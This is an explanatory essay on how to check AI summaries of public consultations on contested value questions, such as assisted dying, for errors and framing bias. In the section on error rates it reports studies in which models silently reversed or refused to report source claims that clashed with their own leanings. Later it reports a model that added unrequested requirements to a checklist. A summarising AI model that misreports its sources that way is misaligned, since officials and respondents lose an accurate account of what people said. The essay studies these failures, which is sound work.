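# Checkable errors and contestable choices in AI summaries of conflicting values

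## What can go wrong when a model summarises conflicting values?

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can condense thousands of written comments into a page of prose. Governments and civic organisations have started to use them when a public consultation brings in more answers than their staff can read. Often the question is about values, such as whether the law should permit something or whose interests should come first. The people who answer disagree, no expert can settle the matter, and the summary has to describe the disagreement to someone who will probably never read the answers.

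A model's summary of conflicting values can contain errors that anyone can prove by checking the answers, and it can also favour one side in ways that are impossible to prove from the answers alone. Researchers who look for bias in models encounter both problems at once.

### From many statements to one text

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a study of 18 models, puts the task in one line:

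S = M(q, Õ)

Here q is the question, M is the model, S is the summary, and Õ is the set of opinions the model receives, which may be smaller than the set people sent in. Each opinion is a *source statement*, which is what a participant wrote or said and what a reader can check the summary against. The study collected 300 source statements for each of ten questions.

Real exercises are larger. UK officials used Consult, a government-built tool that groups free-text responses into themes, on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry (Horton, 2025, *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*). Even grouping responses involves deciding which ones belong together and what to call each theme. The review later informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The formula leaves out this step, in which someone acts on S. More departments will soon be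 acting on such summaries. According to the government's guidance page *Consult* (2026), demand for the tool exceeds capacity, and a full rollout across government should follow in 2027.

Online deliberation platforms such as Pol.is and Decidim, where large groups discuss public questions, are another setting for such summaries. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models could help these platforms by condensing thousands of contributions, but warn that model-written summaries often give minority views too little space. Some methods for aligning AI systems with public values also include a summarising step.

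### Did someone say it?

If a news summary gives the wrong day for a factory fire, a checker can show the mistake by comparing the summary with either the article or what actually happened. A checker can't test "Nobody should take a life" against facts about the world in this way. The US fact-checkers at PolitiFact look for statements rooted in a verifiable fact, and state in their published principles, "We don't check opinions."

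Philosophers disagree about whether moral statements can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that cognitivists think a moral statement expresses a belief, which may be true or false, while non-cognitivists think, roughly, that it has no truth conditions and expresses something closer to approval or desire than to belief. Someone checking a summary doesn't need to settle this dispute. An official who asked for the public's views wants to know what the public thinks, so even if one side of a moral argument is correct, a summary that left out the mistaken views would be a bad summary.

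Readers can still check whether someone said it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for this. A sentence s from the model's output passes if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s", where P is a passage from the source. The reader does not have to judge whether P is true. When many people have contributed, the choice of P matters a good deal. If P is all the responses together, a claim that some people hold a view passes even if only one person holds it. Checking whether a particular participant holds the view requires using that participant's own statement as P.

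The same test covers the factual claims people make as part of their moral arguments. When a committee of the Scottish Parliament asked for views on an assisted dying bill in 2024, many respondents wrote that no safeguard could reliably detect coercion. One practitioner from a jurisdiction with a similar law wrote that in hundreds of assisted deaths they had never seen a patient coerced. These people disagree about the facts as well as about the law. A summary can report both claims faithfully even when it is unclear who is right.

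### Twelve statements on assisted dying

An invented example illustrates the different faults. Twelve people answer the question "Should the law allow assisted dying?" They hold four positions between them. A *position* here means a stance and the reason for it.

| Participants | Stance | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Support | People should decide for themselves how their lives end |
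| 7 to 9 | Oppose | Nobody should take a life |
| 10 and 11 | Oppose | Disabled and old people would come under pressure |
| 12 | Support, with a condition | The government must fund hospice care first |

A model returns this summary:

> Participants disagreed about whether the law should allow assisted dying. Six supported it because people should decide for themselves how their lives end. Five opposed it, three because nobody should take a life and two because disabled and old people would come under pressure. One more opposed it because the government should fund hospice care first.

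The positions are close to real ones. In the Scottish exercise, supporters were more likely to pick reducing suffering, personal dignity and personal autonomy as important factors. According to the Scottish Parliament (2024), opponents tended to choose the sanctity of life, the risk of coercion and the risk of devaluing the lives of vulnerable groups. Participant 12's position also resembles real ones. In *Our response to the Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill*, Hospice UK neither supports nor opposes a change in the law, but insists that the debate must include palliative care. A simple count of votes for and against would not represent either Participant 12 or Hospice UK well.

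### Fidelity errors and framing choices

The last sentence of the invented summary is wrong because it describes Participant 12 as opposing assisted dying, when they support it on a condition. This is a *fidelity error*, a fault that anyone can demonstrate by comparing the summary with the source statements. As a result, a reader would count six people for the law and six against, when seven would accept it in some form and five would not.

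Summarisation researchers have catalogued such faults for years. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) lists four: content that the reference document cannot confirm, wrong names or numbers, wrong relations between things (such as a wrong verb), and outright contradiction. The mistake about participant 12 is a wrong verb, "opposed" instead of "supported". A reader can check for all four by comparing the summary with the document.

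Two other features of the summary are open to complaint. It puts the supporters first, and it groups people by stance, so those who reject all killing share a sentence with those who fear pressure on disabled people. Another writer might have grouped people by reason and put participants 10 and 11 next to participant 12, since all three worry about the conditions in which a sick person would make the choice. These are *framing choices*, decisions about order, emphasis, grouping or naming that the source statements do not settle. A participant might have good reasons to dislike one of them, but could not point to a line in the twelve statements that proves it is a mistake.

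Framing can greatly change the impression a summary gives, even when every sentence is true. The Scottish committee collected views through a short form and a detailed one. In the Scottish Parliament's *Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill* analysis, 74% of the 13,821 short responses supported the bill, 93% of the 7,236 detailed responses opposed it, and the combined responses were 51% to 49% in favour. All three results are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of the exercise. STV News' *Opinions split as 20,000 people have their say* gave both the 74% and the 93%. Campaigners were more selective in their headlines and conclusions. The Christian Institute, which opposed the bill, published *Limited support for divisive Scots assisted suicide Bill*. On the other side, FATE's *Assisted Dying for the Terminally Ill (Scotland) Bill* claimed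 that the results showed an "overwhelming majority of Scots" wanting a change in the law.

That last claim goes beyond framing and fails the "according to" test, because the responses cannot support a statement about Scots in general. The respondents had selected themselves, about a third of the individuals who used the short form lived outside Scotland, and the committee had said beforehand that it would not treat the responses as representative of public opinion.

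Some researchers already score something like these two kinds of fault separately. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, annotators rated each summary for representativeness (how well it captured an individual opinion) and for neutrality (whether it avoided biased language and kept a balanced stance). These ratings correspond only loosely to fidelity and framing. The annotators judged representativeness against opinions they had written themselves, but the model had summarised other people's opinions, so a low rating may only mean that nobody in the original group shared the annotator's view.

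### When a fault becomes a bias

*Model bias* is a repeated tendency of a model to treat one side worse than another. The mistake about participant 12 is little or no evidence of it, because the same model might misread an opponent as a supporter in the next consultation. A model that garbled one statement in twelve, affecting both sides equally, would regularly make fidelity errors without being biased.

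The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model summarises several hundred consultations and always gives each of the supporters' reasons a full sentence but fits the opponents' reasons into a clause, regardless of how many people are on each side. Every sentence might be accurate, but the opponents would still have a fair complaint, which they could make only by looking across many summaries.

There is some evidence of a similar pattern in real debates. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, then measured how well the summaries preserved each speaker's contribution. They preserved contributions from left-of-centre parties better. The differences between parties came mainly from omitted content, and much less from distorted content. Whether a missing speech counts as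 an error depends on what the summary was supposed to contain, but omissions can produce a gap like this even if the summary attributes nothing false to any speaker.

### Where the distinction comes from

The closest precedent for this distinction is in research on news. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) separates *inclusion bias* from *hallucination bias*. A summariser has inclusion bias if a person's group affects their chance of appearing in the summary, given equal prominence in the article. It has hallucination bias if the people it invents come from one group more than another. The paper also uses a catch-all term, representation bias, for any difference between summaries of similar content about different groups, and notes that such a difference need not harm anyone.

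To measure these, the researchers took 683 newswire articles and changed first names, pronouns and titles, so that the same person read as a man in one version and a woman in another. They made 20 versions of each article, which gave 13,660 inputs for each arrangement of genders they tested. They ran seven summarisers, the newest of which were Llama 2 chat models. The systems showed little bias in whom they included, as the odds of appearing in a summary differed between men and women by at most 4%. The measure could detect a larger bias, since the difference rose to 71% when the researchers told one model to focus on the women in the text. But the models also added people who weren't in the articles, and among those whose gender the researchers could identify, between about 81% and 94% were men, depending on the model. Many of the added people were politicians from the period of the articles,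 including Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon.

One of the older systems also tended to describe a woman's appointment as a first. Its summaries contained "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, "first man" once and "first male" never. A single unsupported "first female executive" is a fabrication, but only the count of 23 to one shows a bias.

All of this depends on what counts as an unbiased summary. Steen and Markert wanted a summary to be faithful to its source and not amplify any imbalance in it. Other researchers had asked for equal mention of each group. The choice of standard changes the results. In one news collection, 62% of the gendered words were male. A program that picked three sentences at random scored 0.15 for bias when measured against equal mention and 0.02 when measured against the mix in the articles. Anyone judging the assisted dying summary faces a similar choice,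 since six supporters and five opponents could get equal space or space in proportion to their numbers.

Steen and Markert's older terms, hallucination bias and inclusion bias, do not correspond neatly to fidelity errors and framing choices. Both biases are tendencies across many summaries, whereas a fidelity error is a fault in one. A model that invented equal numbers of men and women would score zero for hallucination bias, even though every invented name was an error. The hallucination measure also counts only people who are absent from the source, so it would miss the mistake about participant 12, who is in the source but is given the wrong stance. Inclusion bias covers whether someone appears in a summary, but not the order or grouping of those who do.

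Cunningham and colleagues later closed some of that gap by extending the pair of terms to debates with many speakers and widening the second term to include distorted positions. They also showed why this needs its own measure. In a toy debate about spending money on doughnuts, they swapped two speakers' opinions and scored the result with BERTScore, a standard automatic measure of how closely two texts match in meaning. The swapped version scored 0.72, higher than a correct paraphrase at 0.62. When they scored each speaker's contribution separately, the swapped version fell to 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56.

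*AdvSumm* (2025), which tests a training method for reducing bias, comes even closer to distinguishing error from framing. It contrasts summaries that invent a person's nationality from their name with summaries whose wording leans left or right. Both are again biases rather than single faults, but a reader can use the article to refute only the invented nationality.

*HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark for language models, averages Steen and Markert's separate measures of word count, inclusion and hallucination into a single summarisation score. As a result, a model that leaves women out can get the same score as one that invents men.

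## Which faults can be checked against the source statements?

The mistake about participant 12 is one kind of fidelity error. A summary can also credit a view to the wrong people, include a view nobody holds, get the numbers wrong or report an agreement that never happened. A checker can find all of these errors using the source statements, though some require reading the whole collection rather than a single statement.

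### Five kinds of fidelity error

*Misattribution* means giving a view to a person or group that did not express it. Suppose the assisted dying summary had said that participants 7 to 9 opposed the law because disabled and old people would come under pressure. Participants 10 and 11 hold that view, so a checker would catch the mistake only by reading the statements of participants 7 to 9, who object to taking a life and never mention pressure. When a summary names groups, such as carers or religious organisations, the checker also needs to know which respondents belong to each. Text-matching scores are little help, since Cunningham and colleagues found that ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, has the same weakness as BERTScore.

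*Fabrication* means reporting a view, reason or agreement that no source statement contains. "Some opponents feared that doctors would misjudge how long a patient had left" would be a fabrication, because none of the twelve statements contains it. The argument is familiar in debates about assisted dying, so an official who knows the subject would not find it odd. To prove that it is absent, a checker has to read all twelve statements. Nobody will do that by hand with 50,000 responses, and a search can miss unusual wording, so failing to find support for a claim is weaker evidence than finding it. Checking is easier if the summary has to cite a statement for every claim, because the checker can start with the cited statement.

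A *reversed stance* is support reported as opposition, or opposition reported as support. The person's own statement usually settles whether this has happened. A summary can also weaken a stance without reversing it, for example by reporting that participants 7 to 9 "had reservations" about taking a life when they said that nobody should do it. The scoring instructions in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) include both faults in the question of whether opinions survive "without reversal, dilution, or flattening". Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, also rate strength separately from direction, since "praises" reports a stronger view than "supports". In their test, PoliSum, a model reads about ten passages of American political commentary from both sides and writes one sentence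 for the left and one for the right.

A *wrong quantity* is a number or quantity word that doesn't match the count. "Most participants opposed assisted dying" is wrong because only five of the twelve opposed it, and "most" means at least seven. "Most opponents objected to taking a life" is right because three of the five did, so a checker has to notice which group "most" refers to. "Many" and "some" have no agreed threshold, so a checker can't prove that "many" is wrong for five of twelve.

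Checking a quantity word such as "most" requires sorting all the statements first, and any sorting mistake carries over into the verdict. *REFER* (2025), a prompting method for opinion summaries, uses one model to sort the opinions and work out how often each occurs, a second to compare the summary with those frequencies, and a third to revise it. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023) proposes a metric that scores how common a summary's opinions are among the source reviews. Two of the summarising systems it tested scored worse than a random summary. Such a metric gives higher scores to summaries that repeat popular opinions, whether or not they use "most" correctly, and it would penalise an accurate sentence about participant 12.

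The last kind is *agreement that nobody expressed*. "Participants on both sides agreed that the government should fund hospice care" presents one person's condition as common ground. This is a fabrication under the definition above, but it deserves separate attention because officials look for common ground and may act on it first. It can also be hard to spot, because often few people would deny the supposed point of agreement. Participants 1 to 6 might well accept that vulnerable people need protection, but they didn't say so, and reporting that they agree is a guess. A checker can refute a claim that everyone expressed a view by finding one statement that doesn't include it, but can confirm the claim only by finding the view in every statement.

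### Checking one claim at a time

To look for all five faults together, a checker can break the summary into single claims of the form "G holds P because of R". G is a person or group, P is a stance (not the source passage, as in the "according to P" test) and R is a reason. The check has four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns.
2. Find the statements that could support each claim. For most claims these are the statements of the people in G. For a count, or a word like "most" or "all", they are the statements of everyone the word covers.
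3. Judge whether those statements support the group, the stance and the reason together.
4. Record the passage that decided the matter, so that someone else can check the verdict.

The invented summary of the twelve statements contains six claims.

| Claim | Deciding statements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Participants disagreed about the law | Any supporter and any opponent | Supported |
| Six supported it because people should decide for themselves | 1 to 6 | Supported |
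| Five opposed it | 7 to 11 | Supported |
| Three opposed it because nobody should take a life | 7 to 9 | Supported |
| Two opposed it because disabled and old people would come under pressure | 10 and 11 | Supported |
| One more opposed it because the government should fund hospice care first | 12 | Not supported |

The score is the share of claims that pass:

fidelity = supported claims / all claims = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

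This number depends partly on how the checker splits the sentences. Someone who separated participant 12's stance from the reason, and did the same for the six supporters, would count eight claims with one failure and get 0.88 for the same summary. Scores for two summaries are comparable only if the sentences in both were split by the same rule.

The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so reversing one person's stance lowers the score as much as reversing six people's. Omissions don't lower the score, so a summary containing only the sentence about the six supporters would score a perfect 1.00. The score also stays the same whether the opponents come first or last.

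Asking readers for a single verdict on the whole summary would be quicker than asking about each sentence, but it hides errors. In most research on summarisation, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human raters apply that rule. They took four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful and had five open models judge each sentence separately. The human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the strict rule with all five models in two of the collections, and with three of the five in the other two. An annotator then checked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found that the source did not support 61 of them. A reader who approves a consultation summary because it seems right overall could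 easily miss a sentence that reverses someone's stance.

### How often current models make these errors

Recent error rates vary widely, and none comes from a public consultation. The most relevant rate for reversed stances comes from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that read like reports from large research projects and averaged 264 words. The two documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which matched models' usual leanings in one and contradicted them in the other. The researchers asked models to summarise the documents, and a separate model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written.

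Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported about 99% of the agreeable claims faithfully but only 66.7% of the contrary ones. On health misinformation, social bias and similar topics, its most common failure was to refuse, which a reader would notice. Tülu 3 70B, an open model, failed in a worse way, by silently reversing the claim. It did this in 6.2% of the documents on those topics before direct preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kind of answers its trainers preferred, and in 46.9% afterwards.

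The models reported moral and political claims much more faithfully. When simply asked for a summary, every model reported at least 86.6% of the claims in the subjective categories faithfully, and silent reversals there stayed at or below 6%. The researchers' explanation is that a model overrides a source only when it holds a confident belief of its own. But when they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, the share of subjective claims it reported faithfully dropped to 30.7%, because it often recast the documents as fiction or thought experiments.

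In consultations, people support their values with claims about facts. Someone might oppose compulsory vaccination because they think vaccines cause autism. A summary that softened or corrected that reason without saying so would misreport the respondent, even though the correction is true. Zahraei and colleagues used constructed documents instead of participants' statements, so it isn't clear how often this would happen in practice. Their results do suggest that checkers should look most closely at the reasons a model is likely to treat as false.

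Unsupported additions are common in other fields. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), which covers summaries of clinical trials, an annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims scored lowest, averaging 1.55, compared with 2.29 for factual accuracy. These scores are one person's judgement of a small sample. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) used a model as the judge and lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5 72B, among twelve models that newer ones have since replaced.

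*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) reports the closest human check for political opinion, using the PoliSum material. Annotators marked the key points in the articles and the summaries, then matched them. With an ordinary prompt, about 64% of the key points in Llama 3.1 8B's summaries had a match in the articles. The best method tested, which trained the model on its own highest-scoring summaries, raised the share to 72%. The average summary from the ordinary prompt had 1.3 matched points and 0.8 unmatched points. Results from an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024 are weak evidence about current systems, but the model was summarising the kind of material in which a point can easily be attributed to the wrong side.

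### Is fidelity a matter of interpretation?

All these figures depend on there being a right answer to whether someone said something. Work in the philosophy of language gives a reason to doubt that there is one. Donald Davidson's essay "On Saying That" (1968) analyses the sentence "Galileo said that the earth moves". On his account, the reporter utters "the earth moves" and claims that some utterance of Galileo's makes the two of them "samesayers". Galileo did not speak English, so the words can't match, and the reporter has to judge that the two utterances amount to the same thing. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore have since argued that people make this judgement very loosely, accepting reports that drop a qualification or spell out an implication, and that a report good enough in one conversation may be misleading in another. If so, deciding whether a change is a fidelity error or a framing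 choice might itself be a framing choice.

The official asked whether the law should allow assisted dying. Suppose participant 12 answered, "Yes, but only after the government has funded hospice care." A summary that lists them as an opponent gives the official the wrong answer, because they said yes with a condition. The government hasn't funded hospice care, so a summary could fairly say that participant 12 opposes changing the law today, but only if it included the word "today". Cappelen and Lepore may be right that the standard for a good report depends on its purpose. In a consultation, the question fixes much of that purpose before anyone writes a summary, so there is less room for loose paraphrase than in ordinary conversation.

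Other statements are harder to classify. "Wonderful, think of what we'll save on pensions" is probably an opponent being sarcastic, but a checker who took it literally would count the speaker as a supporter. "It depends on the person" might be a conditional yes, a conditional no or a refusal to answer.

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) carried out the claim-by-claim check on an unusually large scale and measured how often readers disagreed. Five models summarised 26 recently published books, mostly novels, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. Annotators who had already read the books labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and explained why, with quotations where they could find them. For two of the books, a second reader labelled the same 115 claims and agreed with the first on 91.3% of them.

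That figure slightly overstates the readers' consistency, because most claims were faithful and two people who nearly always answer "faithful" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.621, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 77% of the claims. The readers agreed well beyond chance, but not enough to treat one person's verdict as final.

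Kim and colleagues classified the readers' reasons for rejecting claims. Of these, 36.8% pointed to something the book directly stated, about half required the reader to infer something from several passages, and 7.2% were subjective, such as a view that a character had made no real effort to confront his past. Broad claims could be hard to prove with a quotation, even when an annotator knew at once whether they were true, as one did with the claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism". "Participants valued dignity" would cause the same difficulty in a consultation. The books were mostly novels and the readers had no personal stake in who was right, so people checking a summary about assisted dying may well disagree more.

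One reply to the objection is to ask the respondent. If they confirm that the remark about pensions was sarcastic, the dispute is settled. Many people can be recruited to judge summaries, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 4,500 such annotations. Those raters hadn't written the original statements, though, and a government department often has no practical way to go back to thousands of respondents. Respondents can also misjudge a summary. They may change their minds after reading the other side, or dislike an accurate report because it makes their view look harsh. A respondent's answer is good evidence of what they meant, but if they wrote something else, the summariser isn't at fault for reporting what they wrote.

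Another reply is to use checkers from opposing camps and accept a verdict only when they agree. Each side has a motive to read an unclear statement in its own favour, so when a supporter and an opponent of assisted dying read it the same way, partisanship is an unlikely explanation. Researchers haven't yet adopted this method. The raters in Deas and McKeown's study were six political science students, of whom five described themselves as liberal to some degree and one as moderate. They judged the summaries of right-wing and left-wing opinion about equally good. A conservative rater might have agreed, but the study included none. Opposing checkers can also make the same mistake. A committed supporter and opponent might both want to file participant 12 under "against", the supporter out of impatience with conditions and the opponent to increase the count for their own side.

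The remaining reply is to let checkers mark a claim as undecidable. In *FABLES*, readers used the "can't verify" label for between 0.35% and 4.14% of claims, depending on the model that wrote the summary. They marked many more, between 6.65% and 17.2%, as partly supported. Most of the difficulty therefore came from partly supported claims, and splitting these further would turn some of them into one supported claim and one unsupported claim. If some claims are still undecidable, the score can be a range. For example, if a summary has 20 claims, of which 16 are supported, two are unsupported and two are undecidable, its fidelity is between 0.80 and 0.90. The number of undecidable claims has to be reported with the score, because a lazy or cautious checker could put every awkward claim in that class.

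The replies work better for some faults than for others. Vague and sarcastic statements will leave some verdicts open, and readers may disagree about whether "had reservations" weakens the original too much. But a summary is clearly wrong if it calls five out of twelve "most", or if it says that participants 7 to 9 wrote about pressure on disabled people.

### When the checker is a model

Having people check every claim in every summary is too expensive. The *FABLES* annotations cost $40 per summary. A model could check the claims instead, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary. If both were trained on the usual arguments about assisted dying, the checking model could accept an invented argument because it sounds right. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists correlated errors between models, and a preference for a model's own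 output, among the known failings of model judges.

Early automatic checks performed poorly. Kim and colleagues tested automatic raters on 723 claims, 69 of them unfaithful. The best rater, Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, had an F1 score of 0.955 on faithful claims but only 0.582 on unfaithful ones. For unfaithful claims, F1 combines the share of the rater's flags that were correct with the share of real errors it found. A rater that passed every claim would also have scored well on the faithful ones. PoliSum's automatic measures of stance, target and intensity did even worse. Their correlations with the students' ratings of individual summaries ranged from −0.10 to 0.09.

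Ri and colleagues then tested a wider set of measures on summaries in which they had planted errors. Five annotators highlighted the passages that made an article's main points, and a model rewrote each passage as a short key point. The researchers combined these into summaries and added bad points, which they made by reversing a real point or taking one from the other side of the debate. In one reversed point, an article attacking Ron DeSantis's plan for an election police force became an article praising it. If a summary had *g* good points and *b* bad ones, its true faithfulness was *g*/(*g* + *b*), the same formula as the claim-by-claim score. Its true coverage was *g* divided by the number of key points in the article. The true scores therefore depend on which passages people marked as important, not on people's ratings of the finished summaries.

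The table gives results for faithfulness across 370 pairs of articles and summaries. The last column shows how often a measure picked the more faithful of two summaries of the same article, where guessing would get 50%.

| Measure | Correlation with true faithfulness | Picked the better summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompted to give a score | 0.71 | 53.7% |
| AlignScore, a model trained to judge consistency | 0.65 | 77.3% |
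| MiniCheck, a model trained to check facts | 0.58 | 74.7% |
| BERTScore, precision version | 0.37 | 65.5% |
| SummaC, a detector of contradictions | −0.02 | 31.5% |

The prompted model had the highest correlation but barely beat a coin toss at choosing between two summaries of the same article, which is the task someone comparing drafts would need it for. Ri and colleagues chose AlignScore for faithfulness. For coverage they chose a prompted model, which had a correlation of 0.71 and picked the better summary 73.9% of the time. SummaC had worked on news but did worse than guessing on political summaries, so success on news is not enough reason to use a tool on them.

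Newer models do much better on shorter sources. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 checked claims from AI search answers, and two people labelled separate samples of about 100 claims each. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the first person on 90.2% of claims and with the second on 95.0%. GPT-5.2 agreed on 82.4% and 94.1%. Of the 46 claims that the second person found unsupported, Gemini missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one. Most of GPT-5.2's disagreements with the first person were over 12 claims that the person accepted and the model flagged, apparently because the model applied a stricter test for whether a paraphrase overstated its source.

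A model's strictness depends greatly on its instructions. Asgari and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 news summaries and answers to questions that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. When they only asked for a verdict, the model passed 80.6% of the faithful texts and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. When every text had to pass ten checks, it caught 95.0% of the unfaithful texts but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones. More than half of the faithful answers failed a check that forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, although the human annotators had accepted that amount of inference. The same change had a smaller effect on summaries of chats and meetings, which are closer to public deliberation. The pass rate for faithful summaries of this kind fell from 91.1% to 76.7%.

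The choice of judge mattered much less than the checklist in another of their experiments, on security reports. Three Claude models applying the same checklists agreed to within a few points, while changing the checklist moved the share of correct reports that passed from about 4% to about 96%. All three models came from one company, so they may share errors that this comparison would miss. The result still means that whoever writes the instructions decides how much paraphrase to tolerate, and they should decide before seeing any results. Leaving that decision to the model is risky. When the researchers let a model revise a good handwritten checklist, it added requirements that weren't in the task, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

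A department that wants to use a model as its checker can first test it on the department's own material, using Ri and colleagues' method. Staff take claims they have verified by hand, reverse a stance in some, move a reason to the wrong group in others, and count how many of the planted errors the model finds. They also need to include plenty of unaltered claims, to see whether the model wrongly rejects them. One checklist in Asgari and colleagues' study rejected nearly everything. It would have scored 89% accuracy on a test where nine in ten reports were faulty, but 52% on one with equal numbers of faulty and sound reports.

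## When is leaving a view out an error?

A summary that mentioned only the six supporters of assisted dying would have a perfect fidelity score. Most readers would still call it a bad summary because it ignores the five people who opposed the law. But a checker would need more than the twelve statements to call it wrong.

Showing that a view is missing is easy. Participant 12 can prove that their condition is missing just by reading the summary, whereas proving a fabrication can mean reading every response. But every summary leaves out nearly everything. No summary short enough to be useful could say what was in each of the 50,000 or more responses to the UK water review. Leaving out a view is therefore an error only if the summary was supposed to include it, just as minutes are incomplete if they leave out a decision but not if they leave out a joke.

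An *inclusion rule* specifies, before summarising begins, which positions must appear. Even without one, a few omissions are errors because the summary is presented as complete. For example, a checker can refute "Opponents gave only one reason" by reading the twelve statements. But a summary can leave out participants 10 and 11 without containing a false sentence.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) traces the idea that absence can be a form of bias to media scholars of the 1970s, including Tuchman, who listed omission alongside trivialisation and condemnation. Research on algorithms treats under-representing a group as a representational harm, which is distinct from harm in how a system hands out things like jobs or loans. This work gives good reasons to care about omissions, but it can't settle whether a short summary should have included participant 12's view.

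### Which positions must appear?

The most inclusive rule is that a summary must include every distinct position. This suits a government that wants to find the problems in a bill, because an objection is no weaker when only one person raises it. But it is hard to decide which positions are distinct. Participants 1 to 6 share a reason but presumably worded it differently, and someone who counted every small difference could find twelve positions in twelve statements.

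A threshold rule requires a summary to include a position only if enough people hold it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how AI models answer political questions, takes its threshold from justified representation, a theory about choosing a small set of options that represents many people. If there are *n* people and room for *k* sides, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar enough views is guaranteed representation. For twelve people and four sides, the threshold is three. The supporters and participants 7 to 9 are therefore guaranteed a place, but participants 10 to 12 are not, even though there are four places and four positions. Room for six sides would lower the threshold to two people. Choosing how many sides to describe therefore also determines how many people must share a view to guarantee its inclusion.

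Justified representation also has gaps. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of choosing seven opinions to represent a discussion. Two very popular opinions might satisfy the rule, leaving the other five places open to any opinion. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, requires each chosen opinion to represent roughly the same number of people, but the chosen opinions can repeat each other. With four places for the twelve participants, each opinion would represent three people. The six supporters would get two places, possibly both filled by the same view, and participants 10, 11 and 12 would have to share one.

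Whether a summary should include every position or only those held by enough people depends on whether it is meant to represent ideas or people. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* favours representing people, so a plausible argument is included only if enough people hold it. That makes sense for an official who wants to know how the public would receive a law. It makes less sense in a consultation where respondents select themselves, because a campaign can get its argument over the threshold by recruiting more respondents, while a detailed submission from a body like Hospice UK counts as one response.

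### Dividing 120 words

Other rules say how much space each position gets. Suppose the assisted dying summary has 120 words in which to describe the four positions.

| Position | People | Space in proportion to numbers | Equal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should decide for themselves | 6 | 60 words | 30 words |
| Nobody should take a life | 3 | 30 words | 30 words |
| Disabled and old people would come under pressure | 2 | 20 words | 30 words |
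| Support, once the government has funded hospice care | 1 | 10 words | 30 words |

Proportional space gives every participant ten words. Equal space gives participant 12 thirty words and each of the six supporters five.

Now suppose the writer groups people by stance, with six for, five against and one conditional. The proportional rule gives these groups 60, 50 and 10 words, and the equal rule gives them 40 each. Under the equal rule, the opponents drop from 60 words to 40, though nobody has changed their mind. Under the proportional rule, they get 50 words either way, because merging two groups adds their shares together. But the rule no longer determines how those 50 words are divided, so a writer could spend them all on the argument that killing is wrong and never mention pressure on disabled people.

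The equal rule also gives a group more words if its view is split into several positions. If the supporters had given two reasons, autonomy and dignity, there would be five positions with 24 words each, and the supporters' total would rise from 30 words to 48. A department that chooses equal space first and groups the responses afterwards can therefore move words from one side to the other while following its rule. To prevent this, it has to group the responses before deciding how much space each position gets.

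A less obvious drawback of proportional space is that it sets a minimum level of support for a position to be mentioned. "One would support it once the government funds hospice care" takes ten words, so participant 12's position just fits. In a 500-word summary of 50,000 responses, a ten-word sentence is 2% of the space, so a position would need 1,000 people behind it to get one. Anyone who wants both proportional space and a mention for rare positions has to reserve some words for those positions before dividing the rest.

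*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* makes a case for equalising each side's approval of an answer, rather than the number of words each side gets. Treating the sides symmetrically is a long-established idea of fairness, and it raises the approval of whichever side is least satisfied, in line with the philosopher John Rawls's approach to inequality. It also gives smaller groups, which are often less powerful, more than their numerical share. The paper accepts that equal approval isn't always the right measure. In a consultation, the obvious objection is that a reader who sees four paragraphs of equal length may assume that four similar-sized groups wrote in. Stating each group's size reduces that risk, but the six supporters could still complain that one person's condition got as much explanation as their view.

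### From tweets to written summaries

Researchers have tested summaries against both rules since at least 2018. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, ran eight programs that summarize by selecting existing tweets. One of their three collections held 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, 62% of them by women. The gender balance mattered because women reported serious side effects, such as heart palpitations, that men did not.

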